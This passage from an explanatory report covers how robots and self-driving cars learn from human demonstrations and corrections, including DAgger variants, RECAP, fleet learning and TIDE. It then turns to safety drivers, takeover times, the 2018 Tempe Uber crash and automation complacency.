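Other researchers have tried to avoid that. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only policies that repeat the previous action, and its method trains the policy without interacting with the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state of demonstrations to find out which inputs the policy should ignore. They tested this on two small control problems, which are much simpler than city driving.

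### What replaced the driving networks

NVIDIA and Waymo both still use human driving data, but neither relies on copying alone. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls driving models trained by imitation brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where there are few examples to copy. Its model first learns from demonstrations to write a reason for each decision and plan a path. Reinforcement learning then rewards sound reasons and actions that match them. This stage also rewards paths close to the human driver's and penalizes collisions and jerky movement. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only a path.

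The training data for those reasons could also contain false causes, because a labeller who watches a whole video clip may explain the driver's braking by something that happened afterwards. NVIDIA therefore has its automatic labelling system look for causes only in the two seconds before the decision.

Waymo has changed where its data come from. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but that its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate layer in the car checks each planned path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), supervised and simulated driving can obscure situations that appear only when the car is solely responsible. Waymo has a commercial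 interest in this view, since few competitors have comparable mileage, but the view fits the earlier results. ChauffeurNet's engineers had to invent the situations that their drivers never got into, and a fleet driving by itself encounters some of these as it drives.

### Collecting demonstrations for robots

Companies can record people's everyday driving at little extra cost, but they have to pay people to demonstrate tasks such as folding towels with a robot arm. In *teleoperation*, the most direct method, a person controls the robot from a distance, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. The recording contains the robot's own camera images and the commands it received, which are the outputs the policy will need to produce. An hour of data takes at least an hour of the operator's time and the robot's, so collecting 10,000 hours would occupy five people and five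 robots full-time for a year.

People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. The demonstrator does the task with a copy of the robot's gripper that has a camera attached, and software works out the gripper's path from the images. The device is cheap enough to take into many homes, but a person's arm can make movements that the robot's arm can't.

For first-person video, someone wears a camera while cooking or tidying up, and developers use the footage as it is. This could supply the most data for the least money, but the video contains no robot commands, so software has to estimate where the hands went and translate that into movements for a robot with different fingers.

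Force is the most important thing these methods can miss. A hand holding a paper cup looks much the same whether it is squeezing gently or about to crush it. Teleoperation may preserve some information about force because of how a typical arm controller works. The controller pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, roughly as a spring would:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position).

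If a robot arm has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and its target position is 1 cm below the surface of a table, it presses down with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. If the recording includes both the target and the arm's actual position, a policy can learn to press with that force by copying the target. A hand-held gripper or a head camera records only where the hand went, unless the developer adds force sensors.

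| Method | Equipment | What limits the amount of data | What the recording usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a control device for each operator | Operator and robot time | Direct measurements of touch and force; the operator may not feel the contact either |
| Hand-held gripper | A gripper with a camera | The demonstrator's time | Force, and whether the robot's arm could make the same movement |
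| First-person video | A wearable camera | Finding useful footage and estimating hand positions | Force, robot commands, and contact hidden behind the fingers |

The missing information matters most for two-armed work. In *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, a review of 183 works, Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that folding fabric requires both arms to coordinate their forces as well as their movements. The models they review are first trained on images and text from the internet, then trained to produce robot actions. The earlier training helps a robot recognise a towel, but the network can't predict contact forces or how the material will deform.

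These models also predict many more numbers than a steering network. A typical pair of arms with grippers needs 16 numbers at every step, so a model that plans 50 steps at once, using the action chunking described earlier, produces 800, while NVIDIA's first network produced one.

Sa and colleagues conclude that varied data, including data from different kinds of robots, help a model generalise more reliably than a larger dataset alone. This fits the brake-light example, since more recordings of the same kind repeat the same coincidences. The conclusion also supports using hand-held grippers and video, which can be used in more places than a robot can, if the added variety makes up for what the recordings lack.

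Sa and colleagues credit π0 (2024), a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, with the best two-armed performance of its time on tasks such as folding laundry and assembling boxes. They report that its successor, π0.5 (2025), worked in real homes with high success rates. A success rate is more precise when it is based on more trials. Nine successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to nearly 100% for the true rate, while 90 in 100 give about 82% to 95%. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Sa and colleagues describe the usual score as 1 if the final scene matches the instruction and 0 otherwise, so a robot that knocked over a lamp and then folded the towel would still get full marks.

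### What good demonstrators leave out

Better demonstrators make fewer mistakes for a network to learn from. ChauffeurNet's 60 days of driving demonstrations contained no real collisions, and Pomerleau had already warned that a network must be shown how to recover from mistakes as well as how to drive accurately.

Networks also learn their demonstrators' mistakes. When the driver of Pomerleau's van briefly steered the wrong way, the network learned from that, so Pomerleau replaced some of its stored examples at random to stop such errors from accumulating. Occasional mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out. A network trained to minimise its average squared error, like NVIDIA's, predicts the average of what drivers did in similar situations, which can be steadier than any single driver. But averaging doesn't remove a habit that most drivers share, such as following too closely.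 And if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path leads straight into it. ChauffeurNet reduces this danger by predicting a probability for each possible position and choosing the most likely one.

For similar reasons, a demonstrator's skill tends to limit the policy's. For example, a person teleoperating a robot arm moves it more slowly than necessary, and a policy that copies them faithfully will be just as slow. Sa and colleagues find that robots which also practise by reinforcement learning can succeed more often and work faster than teleoperated demonstrations alone would allow.

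The usual reply is that developers can collect imperfect data on purpose, which is often practical in robotics. An operator can start with the gripper in the wrong place or the towel half off the table, and record only the correction so that the policy doesn't learn the mistake. Noise injection, described earlier, does something similar automatically, and the driving teams altered their camera views for the same purpose.

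In the driving systems, however, engineers designed the recovery instead of having a driver demonstrate it. NVIDIA's engineers chose the command that would return the car to its lane in two seconds, and ChauffeurNet's fitted a smooth curve. This is reasonable when a car is half a metre off course, because almost any competent driver would do much the same. If the car has pulled out too early on a left turn, a designed recovery is less reasonable, because the right correction depends on how an oncoming driver reacts, and the recording doesn't contain that reaction. Bansal and colleagues expected such interactive situations to need exploration in simulation. Better demonstrations may not fill the gap because, as de Haan and colleagues note, putting a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into may be impossible.

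## How do robots learn from human corrections during real work?

To teach a robot through corrections, a developer has a partly trained policy do the job while a person corrects its mistakes, then retrains the policy on those corrections. This gives the policy examples of how to recover from mistakes, which skilled demonstrators leave out. The method is practical for a robot folding towels because a failed attempt wastes only a few minutes. The most successful recent systems also learn from the robot's own attempts, since human corrections are better at removing large mistakes than at making a robot fast or consistent.

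### DAgger, round by round

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues run it in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action she would have taken there.
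4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy lets a car drift 60 cm from the centre of its lane, where the human driver never went, the next round adds images from that position to the data, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back.

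Early policies also reach states that later ones never do, and labelling those states wastes the expert's time. The developer can therefore let the expert control some of the steps at first, say half in the second round and a quarter in the third. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often worked best.

With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

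J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

As before, J is the expected total cost over T steps, and π* is the expert's policy. N is the number of rounds. ε_N is the average loss of the single policy that, in hindsight, best fits the expert's labels across all the states that the N policies reached.

The proof relies on the fact that step 4, retraining on all the data so far, is a "no-regret" method. This means that the average loss of the policies used along the way approaches ε_N as the rounds accumulate. Each policy's loss is measured on the states it reached by itself. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has a loss close to ε_N in the states it reaches.

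The extra cost therefore grows in proportion to T, while the worst case for plain cloning grows with T². With T = 1,000, an error rate of 0.0001 and u = 5, the main term is 0.5, compared with 100 for the quadratic bound. This comparison uses the same error rate for both methods, but DAgger's rate, ε_N, may be higher because its policy has to cope with a wider range of states than a clone sees in its training data. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's loss does not have that shape as a function of its weights.

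The guarantee is useful only if the recovery term u, the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome when the expert takes over immediately, is small. As tasks get longer, u stays constant if the expert can return to familiar states within a few steps, but a single job can also include mistakes that nobody can undo. A robot making coffee can try again after placing a cup badly, but nobody can recover coffee it has spilled.

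### Who decides when the human takes over?

Step 3 is easy when the expert is a computer program but awkward when the expert is a person, who has to supply the right action without carrying it out. For example, a driver might hold a second steering wheel that is connected only to a recorder. She turns it five degrees to the left, sees the car continue to drift right, and turns it further, so the recording contains a sharper turn than she would have made in a car that responded.

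Giving the expert control for some of the steps doesn't solve this. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that constant switching between policy and expert makes the robot oscillate, so it is hard for a person to correct. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, write that DAgger needs constant input from the expert, and that running a policy that is still learning can be unsafe.

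HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a human supervisor decide when to take control. The supervisor watches the robot work, takes over when it gets into an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe. Because the robot carries out the supervisor's commands during the correction, the supervisor can see or feel what each movement does.

A human supervisor who takes over when the robot makes a mistake still has to pay attention the whole time, as Luijkx and colleagues point out. Wang and Kantor note that during a long takeover, she may move the robot far from anywhere its policy would have gone, so her data match the policy's own mistakes less well. The data also contain no expert label for mistakes she doesn't notice. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels every state the learner reaches, so it doesn't carry over directly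 to learning from takeovers.

In SafeDAgger, a method Zhang and Cho developed for driving, a learned predictor estimates whether the policy's action would be close to the expert's, and the expert takes over when it would not. In principle, nobody has to watch continuously, but safety during training then depends on the predictor.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A predictor that catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good decisions would call the human about 59 times. Nine of the calls would be necessary, and one error would get through. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more errors but also add false alarms.

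Luijkx and colleagues adjust this threshold as the robot learns. When their software is uncertain about a plan, it shows the plan to the teacher, who approves it, labels it as the right plan for a different goal, or demonstrates a better one. Her answers show how often the uncertain plans would have failed, and the software uses them to hold a chosen quantity steady, such as the share of failures it catches. It also shows her some plans at random, because otherwise she would never review those with low uncertainty. The method suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as grasping or inserting, because a person can't approve 50 motor commands a second.

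### Fitting the corrections to the policy's own errors

Wang and Kantor keep HG-DAgger's handover rule and try to repair the mismatch afterwards by adding artificial recoveries around each human correction. This is related to noise injection, which disturbs the expert so that she demonstrates small recoveries. With noise injection, the developer has to guess how large the disturbances should be. The policy won't learn to recover from its real errors if they are too small, and it will train on states it never reaches if they are too large. In the new method, software estimates the right size from the policy's behaviour, and nobody has to disturb the human.

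The method is designed for a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise in steps. The software first feeds images from a recorded correction to the policy and compares the policy's predicted actions with what the expert did next. The differences show the directions in which the policy tends to err.

The software estimates how far those errors would carry the robot by running the policy in a simulator while pulling it towards the expert's path. It adds a limited amount of noise to the expert's actions and has the policy remove the noise. The more noise it adds, the more the result resembles what the policy would have done alone. Averaging the expert's actions with the policy's could send the arm into an obstacle, just as averaging different drivers' paths can send a car into one. The software then corrects its estimate for the pull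 towards the expert, creates new starting states at that distance around her path, and adds actions that lead back to the path.

Wang and Kantor tested this on a simulated robot arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room, and in a simpler two-dimensional version. The resulting policies outperformed ones trained on corrections without added noise. They also performed as well as policies trained with the best noise level the researchers could find by trying many, without needing that search.

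However, the expert in these tests was a path-planning program with access to the simulator's internal information. The tests therefore show that the noise estimate is useful, but they don't show whether the method can cope with late, uneven corrections from a tired human operator. The method also needs a simulator to measure the policy's errors, so the developer still combines real corrections with some simulated practice.

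### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

A robot learns from a correction what to do at the moment a person steps in, but it can also learn from the rest of the attempt, where some of its movements save time and others waste it. RECAP, a training method from Physical Intelligence, uses both the corrections and the robot's own movements, including the wasteful ones. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied it in *π*0.6* to a robot-control model that the company had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

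The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when necessary. The team then trains a *value function*, a network that uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how well the attempt is going. An attempt loses one point for each step and receives a large penalty if it fails. When success is likely, the value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The value function estimates progress without predicting the next scene, so it is not a world model, although a world model can also be used to evaluate attempts.

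To judge an action, the software compares the value before it with the value 50 steps later:

advantage = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

The robot receives 50 commands a second, so 50 steps take one second. Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain, and one second later that 230 remain. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second estimate were 270 instead, the advantage would be −20.

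The software labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. It adds this label to the policy's input as a line of text, and during training the policy learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is working, the team sets the label to "positive" to get good actions from the policy. A policy trained only to imitate the same data would reproduce the clumsy movements along with the good ones.

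The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy. Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function estimates, which assumes that the operator's corrections are always good.

The robot, a pair of arms with three cameras, had to fold laundry, make a double espresso with a commercial machine, and assemble cardboard boxes for use in a factory. Time limits ranged from 200 seconds for a T-shirt or an espresso to 600 seconds for a box. The baseline was the same model, trained on demonstrations of the task but not yet on its own attempts.

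- On espresso and the harder laundry task, measured with button-up shirts, the number of successes per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.
- On T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections at all.
- On boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled after the second. Each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections.

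The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Most of the doubling probably came from speed. Halving the failure rate for espresso from 20% to 10%, for example, would raise successes per attempt by only an eighth. Corrections are poorly suited to making a robot faster. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself. Taking over disrupts the work, and even expert operators can't keep the quality of their corrections constant or improve something as subtle as overall speed. On T-shirts, the policy came so close to the speed of the expert who had collected the data that it became hard to correct. DAgger's theory, by contrast, assumes that the expert's label is right in every situation.

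The simpler laundry task is better evidence for learning without corrections than the orange T-shirt experiment, which the paper reports inconsistently. In the T-shirt experiment, the team laid the shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it wrongly, and required the collar to end up facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

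### What did 96 robots learn from one another?

RECAP needs operators who can take over, and a company with hundreds of robots may not have that many operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests whether robots that do the same job can improve a shared policy without further corrections. The policy first learned from human demonstrations and then from human corrections, collected with HG-DAgger from several robots at once. The corrections raised the average success rate across five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%.

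From then on, the policy learned only from actions the robots had chosen themselves. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar passages and used them more often in training, with an extra second on either side. The policy never copied an action from a failed attempt. For example, if one robot dropped a charger on the way to the box, the policy shared by all the robots trained more on the moves other robots had used to get a charger in.

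The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had collected no training data.

| Task | Robots collecting experience | Success after human corrections | Success after fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
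| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The result for flowers changed by only one trial out of 120, which could easily be chance. The other gains are much larger. On all five tasks, the final policies succeeded more often than six people operating the robots remotely. For phone packaging, the 98.3% success rate is 118 successes in 120 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99.5% for the true rate.

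With only eight robots, fleet learning left the policy worse than its starting point on both stool assembly and phone packaging. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have collected enough varied successes to match the failures. HG-DAgger with one robot also produced worse policies than the original demonstrations alone did on the three harder tasks, perhaps because the policies had adapted to a single robot and a single operator. Adding robots helped at first, but performance then levelled off on two of those tasks and declined on stool assembly, possibly because the human supervisors had too many robots to watch.

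Each robot in a comparison worked for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of having many different robots from the benefit of having more attempts.

The method's results also depend on its settings. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search for relevant passages and had the policy copy all successes equally, it reached 64.2%, below the 79.2% it started from, so a robot can evidently get worse by imitating its own successes. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each passage lowered the result to 57.5%.

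The study also reports that its method beat RECAP on every task, including phone packaging, where RECAP reached 75.0%. But the researchers used their own version of RECAP and trained it for a single round. Amin and colleagues saw successes per hour on boxes fall in the first round and double after the second, so the comparison may understate what RECAP can do.

Nobody corrected the robots' movements during fleet learning, but operators still had to label each attempt a success or a failure, put the objects back for the next one, and watch for danger. In one day, 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. The method saves the effort of skilled remote control, but a larger fleet still needs more labelling and resetting of objects.

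### TIDE: retraining within the hour

DAgger uses repeated rounds of correction because each new policy makes new mistakes, and the corrections should address the current policy's mistakes. The same reasoning suggests updating the policy while the robot is working. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that does this. An operator watches a two-armed robot and takes over when necessary, while a separate group of processors retrains the policy. After every five successful attempts, the system produces a new version of the policy, which the robot adopts only between attempts.

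TIDE has no value function. It labels each stretch of 50 actions by who performed it, human or policy, and discards stretches that contain both. Like RECAP's mark, the label becomes an input to the policy, and during work the team sets it to "human". The label doesn't indicate whether an action was good, but the system keeps only attempts that the operator confirms as successful.

The team tried four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel, and packing a metal chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour. For the screwdriver bit, the system kept 41 attempts, totaling 21.6 minutes of robot movement, and the operator was in control for only 3.7% of that time, about 48 seconds.

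In tests without human help, TIDE made more progress on all four tasks than the original policy. It also did better than a policy trained on the same amount of new demonstrations, which suggests that corrections are more useful than extra demonstrations.

Updating the policy during work showed less benefit in the comparison with a baseline called Fixed Policy. Here the team left the original policy unchanged while an operator corrected it for as long as in the TIDE session. They trained it afterwards with the same objective, rules for keeping data, and number of updates, so the only planned difference was when the learning took place. TIDE completed as many bit insertions as Fixed Policy, one more attempt out of 20 on each towel task, and two more on the chain. Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable, and differences this small could be due to chance.

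The gain over the original policy therefore seems to come from the corrections and how the system uses them, while live updating delivers the improvement sooner. This doesn't refute DAgger, because in less than an hour the policy's mistakes may not change enough to make old corrections useless. They might over weeks of work, but Gu and colleagues did not test that or repeat sessions to see how much the results vary.

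### What does a falling intervention rate show?

During the session with the screwdriver bit, the share of time under human control fell. Gu and colleagues treat this share as a measure of how much work the supervisor did, and note that it doesn't separate learning from other changes over time. Developers of supervised systems often have little other evidence that a robot is learning to work alone.

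The number of interventions depends on the human as well as the robot:

interventions = errors × the share of errors the human catches + unnecessary takeovers.

Suppose a robot makes ten serious errors an hour. An attentive operator catches nine and takes over three more times unnecessarily, making 12 interventions. Later in the day, she intervenes only six times an hour. The robot may now make five errors, with the operator catching four and taking over twice unnecessarily. Or it may still make ten, but she has grown tired or trusting, catches only five, and takes over once unnecessarily. Both cases produce the same point on the curve, although the robot has improved only in the first.

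The operator can also improve. After an hour, she may know which awkward movements the robot will recover from by itself, and wait instead of intervening. This saves labour, but the policy might be no better. In TIDE, the trend line also leaves out failed attempts, because it covers only the attempts the system kept.

A robot can have a very low intervention rate and still depend entirely on its human operator. If it needs two seconds of help to align a screwdriver bit on every attempt, the operator is in control for only a few per cent of the time, but the robot would never succeed without her.

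An intervention rate is much more informative alongside tests that show how a robot performs when nobody steps in. Gu and colleagues ran such tests on every policy from the same starting positions and counted the successes. The fleet study did the same on robots that had contributed no data.

### Do these results carry over to roads?

Testing a car on a public road the way a towel-folding robot is tested would mean letting the car make its mistakes there. These methods also need failures earlier, during training. RECAP's value function must be trained on failed attempts to recognise the signs of failure, and the fleet method begins each search with a failure. If the failure rate during the 96-robot run lay between the 21% the policy started with and the 2% it ended with, the robots failed between about 160 and 2,050 times in one day. After a failure, operators put the phone and charger back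 and started again, which isn't possible after a collision at a road junction.

Driving also requires far higher reliability. A phone-packaging robot that fails in 1.7% of its attempts may be useful. At the same rate, the 123,560 unprotected left turns that Cruise counted would have included about 2,060 failures, whereas the company knew of one collision of the kind it was reporting. Moreover, 120 trials are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, because the most likely result in both cases is no failures.

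Stopping is also usually safer for a robot arm than for a car. An arm that stops halfway through folding a shirt usually does no harm, so the operator has time to think. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of an intersection, and another vehicle hit it. Whether a driver can correct a car in time depends on how alert the driver is and how quickly the situation develops. Driving also involves other road users, who react to both the car and the correction.

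The recovery term u is small when a car drifts within its lane or brakes too abruptly on an empty road, so corrections could teach it to avoid such errors much as they teach a robot arm. But if the car pulls out in front of an oncoming vehicle, by the time the supervisor sees the mistake, they may only be able to reduce the speed of the crash. If the supervisor takes over before the car moves, nobody gets hurt, but the data don't show whether the gap in traffic was long enough.

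## How much protection does a safety driver give, and what does the driver hide?

A safety driver can prevent a crash if it develops slowly enough for a person to notice the danger and act. When the driver steps in, nobody sees what the software would have done alone. Drivers also tend to watch less closely as the software improves, so a good record under supervision may be weak evidence of how the car would do without a driver.

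### How long does a takeover need?

To take over, a driver has to notice the hazard, understand it, decide what to do, and move her hands or feet to the controls before she can brake or steer. The car then needs more time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies that measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first action. The average across 520 reported results was 2.72 seconds.

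Individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants heard or saw the start of a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. The average in urgent situations, mostly those with a collision no more than eight seconds away, was 2.25 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds in experiments that compared drivers with and without one.

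The table applies the urgent average to a stationary obstacle, assuming firm braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| | City, 30 mph | Motorway, 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the driver acts | 30 m | 70 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 13 m | 70 m |
| Total distance needed | 43 m | 140 m |
| Warning needed, at the car's initial speed | 3.2 s | 4.5 s |

A motorway driver can often see 140 metres ahead, but a child who runs out 20 metres in front of a car doing 30 mph in a city is only 1.5 seconds away. Many takeovers are also too slow for an unprotected left turn. A car that pulls out at 3 metres per second squared covers 7.6 metres in 2.25 seconds, so a supervisor who reacts only when it starts moving may stop it in the oncoming lane.

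Almost all of the 129 studies used driving simulators, and in most conditions the participants were doing something else when they had to take over. A trained safety driver with her hands near the wheel should be faster. But in studies where the average takeover time was longer, times also varied more between drivers, so a developer who plans for the average will leave some drivers too little time. According to earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds is adequate. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, still describes the relationship between the time available, the time taken and the outcome only qualitatively.

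The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary drivers using assistance systems that steer and control speed while they watch the road. They measured *time to collision*, the gap to the car in front divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

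Braking raises the time to collision only if the car decelerates, relative to the one in front, at more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a 30-metre gap, the time to collision is three seconds, and the relative deceleration must exceed 3.3 metres per second squared to raise it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Most drivers who braked or steered had started before the system switched off, so the 1.2 seconds is not a reaction time.

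### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

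| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
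| 1.5 | Finds her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that it can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

The software had nearly six seconds to react, but each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even as she walked across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

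Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the crash, the software slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the car's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

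This left the operator as the main protection, and a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Two seconds is slightly less than the average time for an urgent takeover, so even an attentive driver might have been too late.

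Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the roughly ten months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Around that time, Uber stopped putting two people in each car. The second person had recorded unusual events, but a tablet now made this easy enough for the driver to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars.

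The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### Why does supervision weaken as the software improves?

The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cited evidence of this from air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail rarely, so improving the software can make the operator less likely to notice when it does fail.

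If a car averages 25 mph and needs help once every 10,000 miles, its driver has to step in once every 400 hours, or once every 100 four-hour shifts. If the software improves so that the car needs help a tenth as often, a driver who works 250 shifts a year will step in about once every four years. She has to stay ready for something that almost never happens, and every shift without a problem gives her another reason to trust the car. The Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times with the software in control.

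The safety driver's attention can also fade even if she never decides to trust the car. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring reduce vigilance and slow takeovers.

Experiments on takeovers also show how much expectation matters. Zhang and colleagues compared results within studies, where participants faced similar conditions apart from the factor being tested. Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Drivers who could anticipate a request to take over were about half a second faster, although only a few studies tested this. Drivers who received no request at all were nearly 0.6 seconds slower. A safety driver who meets her first fault in months is more like the participants taking over for the first time, and she may get no warning if the software has misclassified the situation. The review could not measure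 the effect of long hours or drowsiness because many studies did not report them.

Uber changed its supervision before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Each car again carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events and act as a second monitor. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. To reduce fatigue, Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

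The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera had begun to address the weaknesses in oversight. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can detect someone watching a phone, but it may miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. Uber also made changes that relied less on the driver's attention. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second suppression, and cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. Under the assumptions used in the table of stopping distances, the lower speed reduces the distance needed for a takeover and a full stop from about 74 metres to 34.

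### How does a good driver hide bad software?

If every fault that the driver misses leads to a crash, then

crashes per mile = faults per mile × the share of faults the driver misses.

A car that needs intervention every 10,000 miles, with a safety driver who catches 99% of the faults, will crash once every million miles. Without the driver, it will crash once every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often. The supervised crash record alone isn't enough to work out how often the car would crash without the driver.

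| Miles per fault | Share the driver catches | Miles per crash with the driver | Miles per crash without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The software in the last row is ten times better than in the first, but the crash rate is the same because the driver misses ten times as large a share of the faults. A developer looking only at crashes would conclude that the software had not improved. In the middle row, the software is as good as in the first, but a less attentive driver makes it look five times worse.

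The calculation leaves out crashes that the driver causes, as when one of Uber's operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. It also leaves out faults that do no harm because another road user gets out of the way. Though rough, it still shows why developers count interventions as well as crashes. In a million miles, the first car would have about one crash and 99 successful interventions, and the interventions are much better evidence of how often the software fails. But developers can use them to estimate how often the car would crash without a driver only if they know which interventions prevented a crash.

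### Which interventions were necessary?

A driver may take over because a crash is imminent, because the car is making her nervous, or because she wants to turn into a side street. Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers and kept 6,206 after using signal-based rules and then human video review to exclude planned lane changes, turns, stops at lights and unclear cases. Some of the remaining takeovers were still not responses to danger.

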